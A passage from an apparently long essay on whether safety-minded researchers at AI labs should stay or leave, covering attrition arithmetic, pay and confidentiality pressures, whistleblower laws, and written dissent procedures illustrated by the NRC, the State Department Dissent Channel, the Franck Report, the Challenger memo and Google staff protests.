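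Turner answered that saving influence can explain why someone avoids a risky public statement, but not why they refuse help that carries no risk to them, such as a private introduction. He also thought the contract might be the clearest red line Google's AI project would ever face, and asked when insiders would ever win a binding provision if they couldn't win even one there. When people stay after their company crosses a line they had publicly pledged to hold, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they won't act on their next pledge either.

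Influence can also disappear before anyone uses it. Suppose Lena has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing her position through a reorganisation, a new manager or exhaustion. After three years, she has about a one in three chance of still having the influence she saved. Waiting makes sense if the later decision is about three times as important as the current one, or if she is three times as likely to change it. Objecting now may also increase her influence rather than use it up, since people will probably be more willing to listen to a researcher who objected to a small fault and turned out to be right.

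Critics of working at AI labs argued in 2025 that waiting is especially risky for an employee who plans to raise the alarm in an emergency. Labs may limit their most important secrets to senior staff as the stakes rise, so she may not see the evidence. She can probably raise a public alarm only once, because the lab will then keep her away from sensitive research. And since the danger may build gradually, she could keep waiting for proof that would convince outsiders until it is too late to help.

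### Who replaces the people who leave

The composition effect behind premise 2 is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a team of 100 includes 30 people who are worried about its work. Ten of them leave, and the lab hires ten replacements, of whom one is worried. The team now has 30 − 10 + 1 = 21 worried members. More generally, if L worried people leave and a share p of their replacements is worried, their number falls by

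L(1 − p).

If someone worried about safety leaves the team and their replacement has a 10% chance of sharing that worry, each such departure leaves the team with 0.9 fewer worried members on average. The loss disappears if the replacement is certain to be worried too, but nobody knows the real chance at any lab. It probably falls when a lab gets a reputation for ignoring safety, because worried people stop applying.

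| What happens | Worried members | Team size | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Ten worried members leave and the lab replaces them | 21 | 100 | 21% |
| Ten worried members leave and their posts stay empty | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| Nobody leaves, but the team doubles | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Ten leave, the lab replaces them, and the team doubles | 31 | 200 | 15.5% |

Fast hiring lowers the share of worried people slightly more than ten resignations do. A researcher who wants colleagues with her outlook might therefore achieve more by helping with hiring than by just staying. If she raised the worried share of 100 new hires from 10 to 15 per cent, she would add five worried people, while leaving would remove 0.9.

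The effect can grow or shrink as views spread among colleagues. If the worried group wins people over and grows by a fifth each year, a group of 30 becomes 52 after three years, a majority, while a group of 21 becomes only 36. If the confident majority wins people over instead and the worried group shrinks by a fifth each year, 30 falls to 15 and 21 falls to 11. The original gap of nine people narrows to four or five, so those who stayed preserved less than they had hoped.

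A small group of objectors may also fail where a slightly larger one would succeed. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of 20 to 30 people settled on a name for a picture, and a committed minority then pushed for a different one. Minorities of about a quarter could win over the whole group, while smaller ones failed. If AI teams worked like that, worried members could change their team's view only if they made up about a quarter of it. But nobody in the experiment had to risk a promotion or give up a belief they cared about, so this is weak evidence about a lab.

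If managers never listened to the 30, the group loses no influence by shrinking to 21. The composition effect is then no reason to stay, and the ten who leave at least take their skills away from the project. But managers who have ignored the minority in the past may listen to it later. OpenAI's executives dismissed the warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, but the company built new monitors after it. Having people on the team who already understood the problem may have helped, although waiting for a disaster to make managers listen is a poor plan.

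Researchers who leave can also change their colleagues' minds, though not if they leave quietly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns, Curi reported. If each of the ten people who left persuaded one colleague who stayed, the team would have 31 worried members, one more than it started with.

### Credit that safety staff lend a lab

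A lab with respected safety researchers looks more responsible, and sometimes it deserves to. If Lena's colleagues can stop a dangerous release, regulators and customers are right to be reassured by their presence. But the lab gets too much credit when outsiders overestimate the researchers' power. A minister might assume that a safety team approves every model, when it only writes advice that product managers can ignore. Similarly, job applicants might see a well-known safety researcher on the staff and assume that she has checked how the lab is run.

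Staff can partly correct this by being candid. The Anthropic employees who endorsed Coxon's criticisms made their presence harder to interpret as approval. Lena could describe her team's powers accurately whenever someone asks, and object if the lab cites her work to defend a decision she opposed. If her employer forbids both, her silence will tend to support whatever the company claims.

### What wears influence down

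Pay is the easiest pressure to measure. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that arrive in instalments, often over four years, and researchers who leave early lose the instalments they haven't yet received. Suppose Lena gets a new grant worth $1 million every year, and each grant arrives in four equal annual parts. After a few years, she would always lose between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by leaving, so there is never a good year to resign or to annoy the person who decides on her next grant. The most sought-after researchers are freer, because they can negotiate better terms and another lab would gladly compensate them for the shares they lose.

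One of Turner's readers argued that paying DeepMind's staff in Google shares draws them away from DeepMind's stated mission. Turner himself worried that if several senior people planned to threaten to resign together, the company could offer some of them retention bonuses of $15 million each, and the rest would no longer know who was still committed. A friend had once promised to think Turner "a massive jerk" if he did anything selfish because of his shares. Such a promise is easy to arrange and probably useful, since it adds a social penalty for giving in.

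Friendships usually have the opposite effect. Lena eats lunch with the people whose project she wants to stop, and she knows how hard they have worked on it. She may soften a criticism out of kindness without noticing. Knowing her colleagues may also improve her judgement, since outsiders can be unfair to people they have never met. But better judgement doesn't help if she can no longer tell them they are making a dangerous mistake.

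A gradual change of view is harder to detect, because it feels like learning. Hassabis thinks he matured, while Turner thinks Hassabis gave up his conditions one by one. Both accounts of the same events could be accurate. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles, and he later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Lena can protect herself a little by writing down what she believes now and what would change her mind. On 1 January 2026, before his campaign began, Turner recorded a prediction about whether he would leave DeepMind that year.

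Confidentiality terms make such checks harder. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. The terms that bind current staff matter more to someone who stays. If Lena can't describe the project to anyone outside, she can test her worries only on colleagues, who have the same reasons to be reassured as she does.

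### Dismissals at OpenAI and silence at Google

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the three published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI added that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

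The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both their accounts and OpenAI's statement that all three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

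According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. That could mean they had shared something they shouldn't have, or only that they valued their privacy. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

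The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But the dismissals can frighten other staff even if OpenAI's account is true, because the company has not said exactly which actions broke its rules. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Whoever takes over that job has to guess how much they may say, and will probably say less than the rules allow.

Turner struggled to get answers at Google. Senior managers assured him that the leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He emailed three chief executives within the company about its work for immigration enforcement, but none replied. Hassabis did reply to a later proposal on military contracts and asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google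 announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned in October and urged her colleagues in an internal letter to "stay human". Even when a company offers many ways to raise concerns, its staff can be worn down if nobody with authority responds.

### What whistleblower law protects

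California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff who report dangers. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it.

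This protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover Lena. It also doesn't cover what staff tell journalists or outside safety groups. But an older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities or a supervisor, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Lena's lab had promised in its framework that people would review such experiments, and then stopped the reviews, she could report a legal violation in addition to her own concerns.

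No equivalent federal law covers AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, prefer this standard to California's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offers nearly the same protections and extends them to contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act contains another version of these protections.

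All three were still proposals in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the next Congress to set safety standards two months later. A separate law already gives staff of federal contractors, which include several AI labs, some protection when they report serious dangers to Congress or an inspector general. A bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's list for 30 November, according to Newsroom America (2026).

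In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A worker who reports to the authorities and sees no adequate action can go public and still be protected from reprisal. She can also go public at once, with the same protection, if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove it had another reason. These rules don't apply in Britain, but British law can protect a worker who reports a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even when the employer has broken no law.

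Retaliation remains difficult to prove everywhere. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A law against retaliation helps only if a court can determine the real reason for a dismissal. That may take years, during which the researcher has no influence inside the lab.

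### Weighing influence against the work

In the earlier example, Lena would avert 19 out of 100 units of harm by refusing. Suppose she instead joins the project to argue for human review of every training run, which would halve the harm. To avert as much expected harm as she would by refusing, she would need at least a 38 per cent chance of winning that argument, because 0.38 × 50 = 19. An ordinary engineer, whose refusal averts only 5 units, would need a 10 per cent chance, but managers are also less likely to listen to them.

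Lena could also decline the project and argue from another team for human review. She would then avert the 19 units and keep some chance of averting more. So even a good argument for staying at the lab doesn't by itself justify doing the harmful work. To justify that, she would have to show that working on the project gives her much more influence over it than she would have from another team. That is possible, since people on the project see its faults first and may resent advice from someone who refused to help. She also has to compare staying with what she could do elsewhere, such as testing the lab's models for an outside evaluator.

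### Signs that staying is not working

Lena can choose her tests before she has a year of effort to justify. She could write down five decisions she hopes to change within a year, estimate her chance of changing each, and give a copy to a friend outside the lab. If she put each chance at 40 per cent and the decisions were independent, she would fail at all five only about 8 per cent of the time. Five failures would therefore be good reason to think she has much less influence than she believed.

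How people turn her down matters too. If her manager rejects a proposal and explains why, she can improve it or learn that she was wrong. If he spends six months promising to look at it, or if she hears about decisions only after other people have made them, she is not really taking part. Losing access to plans she used to see is another bad sign, particularly if it follows an objection.

Reorganisations are harder to interpret. OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme risks from AI models, and divided its duties among other groups. CTech reported that Brockman described this as integrating safety more deeply with research and development. A member of such a team could check whether anyone still has authority to delay a release, and whether that person answers to the manager who wants to launch the product. Limits on research can be just as ambiguous. eWeek's *OpenAI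 Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* includes the company's reply that it had expanded its economic research. An employee can compare the findings her team wrote up with those the company published.

Lena should also watch her own behaviour. She may soften warnings before anyone asks her to, or defend the lab at dinner more readily than she criticises it at work. Suppose she wrote a year ago that she would leave if nobody reviewed the training runs, and the lab has now ended the reviews. If she has begun to think of reasons this case doesn't count, she should explain them to the friend who has a copy of what she wrote.

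## How a written internal case can change a decision

Lena will probably begin by telling her manager that a weekly summary is too little oversight for the project. If he disagrees or lacks the authority to change the plan, she can put her argument in a written case and send it to someone who has that authority.

When an employee puts her objection in writing, colleagues can check her figures and show her where she is wrong. An executive she has never met can read her exact argument, whereas a spoken warning tends to get vaguer each time someone passes it on. The document is also dated, so a manager who rejects it knows that other people may read it if the project goes wrong.

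A permanent record also brings risks. Someone who sues the lab may be able to obtain its internal documents, and a memo about a danger helps to prove that the company knew of it. This gives managers a reason to act on the memo, but also to ask staff not to write such things down. If the document leaks, managers may spend more time looking for the source than considering the argument. Or someone may thank Lena for the memo, file it and do nothing more.

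### From a worry to a recorded answer

Lena first needs to know who can change the plan and when that person will decide. Her manager assigns the work, but a research director may approve the design. If her objection reaches the director before he approves it, he can add a safeguard with little extra work. A week after approving it, he would have to undo his team's work and admit a mistake. It also helps to send him something he has to answer. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, a desk officer in Washington admitted to not reading embassy cables when busy, but said a memo requiring a policymaker to tick yes or no "makes a difference".

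She then has to make a claim that somebody could show to be false. She and the director can argue for months about whether the oversight is inadequate, but if she writes that the summaries left out four of the six serious faults in a set of past runs, he can have someone check by the end of the day. She should also separate what she saw in the logs from what she fears will happen later, so that a reader who doubts her forecast can still accept her findings.

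The director will find it easier to agree if she offers an alternative he could accept. For instance, if she proposes human review of every training run, he could keep the project and wouldn't have to choose between her and everyone who wants it. But a safeguard can be easy to accept because it does very little, so she should decide beforehand on the minimum that would address her concern.

Before sending the document, Lena can show a draft to a few colleagues, including one who supports the project. They may find mistakes, and she can answer their best objections in the text. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, similarly advise dissenters to anticipate counterarguments, approach possible allies one at a time and explain how their position serves the organisation's mission. However, every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

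Lena may also need a senior sponsor, who can raise the issue at meetings she doesn't attend. Six sympathetic teammates may make her feel better, but none of them can change the plan. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) interviewed managers and professionals in several industries and concluded, in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, that it matters whether people speak to peers or superiors, and inside or outside their own unit.

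Finally, she should ask for a written decision, with reasons, by a particular date. Not replying is the easiest way to refuse, because nobody has to defend the refusal. Turner, for example, never received an assessment of his 25-page proposal on military contracts. State Department rules, by contrast, require an office proposing an action to pass on any other office's written dissent to the superior who makes the final decision.

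If the director says no, Lena can challenge the reasons on appeal. She might show that the director relied on a wrong figure, or that new results have come in since. If she only repeats her original argument, the person hearing the appeal has little reason to overrule a colleague.

### How managers respond to people who speak up

Much of this advice resembles what managers say has worked for them. In 2001 Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and two colleagues published a study of "issue selling", or getting top managers to pay attention to an issue. They asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe their attempts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. In 82 accounts, the managers emphasised how to present an issue, whom to involve and when to raise it. They also relied on knowing who had influence, what the hospital was trying to achieve and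 how people there expected proposals to look. Ashford and James Detert later turned such findings into practical advice. Their first two recommendations, in the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, are to tailor the pitch to the audience's goals and knowledge, and to explain how the idea fits the organisation.

The hospital study records what managers believed had worked, which may not be what actually worked. A manager whose boss already wanted a change could easily credit a good presentation for it. Lena's problem may also be harder than the managers' because she wants the lab to slow down something it is keen to do.

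In *Leadership behavior and employee voice* (2007), Detert and Ethan Burris examined when employees speak up, using data from 3,149 employees and 223 shift managers in a restaurant chain. The employees rated how open their general manager was to ideas, how safe they felt speaking up and how often they did it. The researchers then followed the shift managers for ten months, adjusting for how much each had spoken up before. Openness predicted speaking up in both groups, partly because people felt safer. An inspiring leadership style predicted it only among the 3,149 employees.

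Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* reports that leadership explained only an extra 6 per cent of the variation in speaking up among the employees and 2 per cent among the shift managers. Detert and Burris thought openness might matter more in jobs that are harder to leave than a cook's, since a cook can go to the restaurant down the street. It might therefore matter more for AI researchers who would lose shares by leaving.

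Employees who do speak up may pay for it if they challenge how things are done. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging suggestions, which aim to change accepted practice, with supportive ones, which defend it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication* describes three tests:

| Who took part | What Burris compared | What happened to challengers |
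|---|---|---|
| 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors | Type of suggestion and performance ratings | Lower ratings |
| 45 business students and professionals acting as managers | Reactions to written examples of each type | Seemed less loyal and more threatening, got lower ratings, and had ideas accepted less often |
| 51 teams of four undergraduates running an imaginary bookstore chain | Suggestions made during the task and the leader's response | Lower ratings and less support for their ideas |

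The restaurant data alone can't show which came first, because poor performers might challenge their bosses more often. The experiment with written examples makes that explanation less likely. Lena's proposal is a challenge, but she may be able to present it as support for something the lab already values, such as a published promise to supervise its models. She should still make the disagreement clear enough for the director to notice.

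### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

A lab worried about groupthink might ask someone to argue against Lena's project as a devil's advocate, even if that person privately supports it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that seemed to come from other members of the group but were written by the experimenters. Two of the others always shared the participant's preference for a low award. Depending on the condition, a third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

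In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes a study in which a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate used identical arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had read the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, while those who had read the sincere dissenter thought more widely. In a second study by Nemeth and two colleagues, sincere dissenters also led people to more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, whether or not participants knew what the advocate really believed.

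Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. People usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among group members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how people thought and searched during short tasks, not whether companies made safer decisions. Still, they give Lena a reason to sign her document and say that she believes it. Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single challenger can free others to disagree with the majority even when the challenger is wrong. Lena could therefore help a colleague who has doubts speak up, even if the director finds a mistake in her argument.

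### A regulator that must answer its staff

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, can file a formal "differing professional opinion" if they think a position the agency has adopted is mistaken. A separate process lets them object to a draft.

A directive from the NRC (2023) requires the employee to submit a summary of the agency's position, their own view, its importance for safety, what might happen if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. The employee must also say whom they have already talked to, and can suggest people to review the case.

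A panel, normally of three, then investigates. If the employee supplied a list of names, one member comes from it, and the chair can't be the employee's immediate boss or that person's boss. When an employee disputed an inspection report on the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi in 2017, for example, the NRC took its panel from headquarters and two regional offices that don't oversee the plant. Before investigating, the panel and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a different question from the one the employee asked. A senior official considers the panel's report and explains their decision in writing. The official doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, but the employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

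This thoroughness made the procedure slow. Until 2026 the agency aimed to decide within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle any appeal within another 77. The document list in NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) shows that one case lasted from October 2008 to November 2009. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target for a decision to 11 to 21 business days. Officials will now first rank how much the issue matters for safety, and staff who work on a case will do nothing else until they finish. A faster answer would help Lena, whose project might take less than six months. But the ranking could go wrong, since employees may be objecting precisely because officials underestimate a danger.

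There is little evidence on how often written objections change decisions. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions, but not how many of those decisions changed the agency's position. Nine of the 12 submitters who still worked at the agency answered a survey. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. The survey left out submitters who had quit, who may have been less satisfied. In 2000, an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that people did not see the procedure as an effective way to resolve differences.

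Dissent procedures can serve purposes besides changing decisions. In interviews NRC staff conducted for *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), managers and others largely agreed that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because employees should be able to get a formal response. Managers could therefore think the system was working well while an employee who wanted a safer plant thought it had failed.

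### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in the early 1970s, after disputes over the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send confidential messages directly to the department's leaders. The department promised "serious, high-level review and response" in its *Dissent Channel* (1998) rules. The office that manages the channel must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a full reply within 30 to 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017). Unlike at the NRC, no independent panel investigates.

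Diplomats have used the State Department's Dissent Channel more often than NRC staff have used their own dissent process. Berndt and Holzer counted 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. In April 1971, before the channel formally existed, Archer Blood and his colleagues in Dhaka protested the Nixon administration's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. The administration did not change its policy, and Blood lost his post.

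The Congressional Research Service concluded that the few dissent messages that had become public rarely affected policy. Dissent over Iraq in 2003, Syria in 2016 and the travel ban in 2017 apparently changed nothing, although nearly 1,000 people signed the message about the ban. The exception was a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping bring about the Dayton peace agreement three years later. That message leaked, so it is hard to know whether its effect came from the channel or the publicity.

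Berndt and Holzer are more positive. Both worked at the department, and Holzer helped to run the channel. They say messages have led officials to review policies, adapt them or change their timing, and have influenced how leaders later thought about a problem. This could be true, since small changes attract less attention than reversals, but outsiders can't check it while the messages stay secret.

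Leaders can refuse to acknowledge a message. Staff of the US Agency for International Development used the channel in 2025 to oppose the agency's dismantling. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), one of them said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that their cable existed. The cable prompted inquiries in Congress, according to the journal, but the government dismantled the agency anyway. Lena is asking for much less than the reversal of a president's foreign policy, and an NRC-style panel could test her claim about the summaries.

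### The Franck Report arrived too late

In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired their seven-member committee at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. In the Franck Report, dated 11 June, they argued that such an attack would start an arms race and make it harder to reach an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

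The Franck Report had expert authors, a clear argument and an alternative. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level before anyone used the bomb. He took the report to Washington with Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory's work. They were unable to meet Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so they left it with his office. Compton attached a letter pointing out that the report had not considered how many people might die in a longer war.

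The Franck Report came too late to influence the main recommendation. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and two other scientists then considered the alternatives for the committee, and reported on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee soon confirmed its recommendation. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the Franck Report, later said that he and his colleagues might as well have dropped it into Lake Michigan, and there is no clear evidence that Stimson ever read it.

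The effort failed mainly because Franck and his colleagues did not find out who would decide and when. Franck's sponsor then weakened it further by delivering their argument together with his own objection. Better timing might not have been enough, because members of the Interim Committee had already met on 31 May and discussed a demonstration. They worried that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might move American prisoners to the test site. Franck and his colleagues wrote mostly about the world after the war and did not answer these worries in detail.

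### The Boisjoly memo got a weak yes

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, but hot gas had damaged the rings on several flights. On one flight, the main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup ring as well. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, that the same thing could happen in a joint where the backup might not work, and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to solve the problem.

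Thiokol did set up a team in August, but its members struggled to get the people and parts they needed while the Shuttle kept flying. One of their managers, Robert Ebeling, began a memo that October with the word "HELP!"

On 27 January 1986, freezing weather was forecast for the next morning's launch. Boisjoly and other engineers persuaded Thiokol to recommend waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest previous launch, about 12°C. NASA officials challenged their evidence. During a private discussion among Thiokol's managers, one told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had received Boisjoly's memo six months earlier, changed his mind. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

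Boisjoly had reached a senior manager and described the danger well, but his memo failed to get a recorded answer. Thiokol seemed to agree by creating a team, but nobody committed in writing to a deadline or to stopping flights if the team missed it. Boisjoly hadn't asked for a halt either, so the company could grant his request while the danger continued. His memo was also private to Thiokol, although NASA decided when to launch. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

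The memo also did not cover temperature, so the engineers had only a few hours on the night before the launch to put together an argument about the cold. After the crew died, the commission published the memo, which made it much harder for Thiokol to deny that its managers had known about the danger.

### Channels that AI companies publish

AI companies have also published ways for staff to raise concerns. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, released in October 2024, lets employees go to managers, the legal and human resources departments, or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI also promised not to retaliate and accepted that staff may report to government agencies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, the company told employees to use the same policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns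 about how the company applies it. It said it would track and investigate these reports.

Anthropic made similar promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. Staff can anonymously tell the company's Responsible Scaling Officer about possible violations. Anthropic also promised to create a way to take complaints about that officer to the board of directors, to investigate reports, and to correct any violations it confirms. Google's code of conduct, which covers DeepMind, encourages staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right, and directs them to managers, human resources or a helpline that accepts anonymous reports.

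These channels work best for an employee who thinks the company has broken a rule. If Lena only thinks the plan is unwise, an investigator could correctly find no violation and close the case. The NRC gives such an employee an independent panel, a written decision with reasons and a right of appeal. None of the three companies promised the same in these documents. Lena can still ask the director for these things, and a lab could adopt the procedure without waiting for a law.

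### A one-page case against Lena's project

Suppose that Lena's lab has already run a small pilot in which its current model carried out 40 experiments. She reads the full logs and compares them with the summaries. With these invented results, her page might look like this:

| Part | What Lena writes |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | By 12 March, a week before the project starts, please decide whether a person will review every training run. |
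| Current plan | The model will plan, run and evaluate about 30 experiments a week. People will read one weekly summary. |
| Claim | The summary will miss serious faults, and we will build later experiments on the results. |
| Evidence | I read the logs of all 40 pilot runs. Six had serious faults, such as test questions in the training data. The summaries mentioned two of the six. |
| What could happen | At this rate we would miss about three faults a week. One of them could weaken the new model's safety training without anyone noticing. |
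| Proposal | A person reads each log before anyone uses the result. At two hours per log, this takes 60 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. |
| Best objection | Review will delay some experiments by a day. I think this is worth it for the first three months, after which we can look at what the reviewers have found. |
| What would change my mind | Colleagues hide 20 faults in a test set of logs, and the summaries report all of them. |
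| Reply | Please answer yes, no or with another safeguard, and give your reasons in writing. If the answer is no, I would like the head of safety to review it. |

The page contains most of what the NRC asks its employees to submit. Lena can put the logs in an appendix, where sceptical readers can check the six faults without everyone else having to read the logs. The NRC also tells submitters to avoid people's names and derogatory remarks, which is good advice here. If she accused the project's leader of recklessness, he would probably defend his character instead of discussing the summaries.

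Lena should be honest about how little data she has. The summaries missed a fault in 4 of 40 runs, or 10 per cent, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 24 per cent. At 30 runs a week, that means between about one and seven missed faults a week. Even if the summaries reported all 20 hidden faults in the test she proposes, they might still miss up to about 14 per cent of similar ones, and the model might make mistakes that her colleagues didn't think to hide. She might therefore promise to accept the summaries for three months after a perfect score, instead of dropping her objection for good.

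The director may still say no. If he writes that no reviewer could understand a log in two hours, Lena can time herself reviewing ten logs and appeal with the results. If he says yes, she should ask who will review the logs, when they will start, and whether the experiments will stop if nobody has time to read them.

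## What internal objections have achieved at AI companies

An employee who objects internally may not know how likely the objection is to work, because AI companies do not publish how many objections they receive or accept. The evidence comes from a few disputes at Google and OpenAI that became public. In several of them, staff got at least part of what they asked for, but it is often hard to tell whether their objections were the reason.

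### Project Maven and Google's first AI principles

Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, became controversial inside the company after an engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about it on an internal blog. According to an account on the AI Now Institute's website, many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to pick out people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought that if the company could do such work without a backlash from its staff, "we would have crossed a significant line".

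In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel Project Maven, its AI contract with the Pentagon, and promise never to build technology for warfare. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019. A few days after the announcement, it published its first AI principles, which included a section titled "Applications we will not pursue". There it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

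The protesters had leverage because Google needed them and they could easily find other jobs. But the contract was also cheap to give up, at a few million dollars, and academics outside the company were criticising it too. Google then wrote rules for all its future work, and cited them in October 2018 when it withdrew from the bidding for the JEDI cloud contract. These steps are stronger evidence of staff influence than giving up the first contract, because a company that only wanted to end an embarrassing news story had little reason to take them. However, Google also gave its missing certifications as a reason for leaving JEDI.

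The petitioners did not get the full ban they wanted. As TIME pointed out in 2024, the principles let Google develop potentially harmful technology if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and they did not rule out selling AI to military customers. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but it had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do, because the data company Palantir took over the work on Maven.

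### The 2024 letter and the revised principles

Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 after reports that Google was selling cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military. They asked their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent future military use. They could cite Google's own principles, and AI companies were competing hard for people with their skills.

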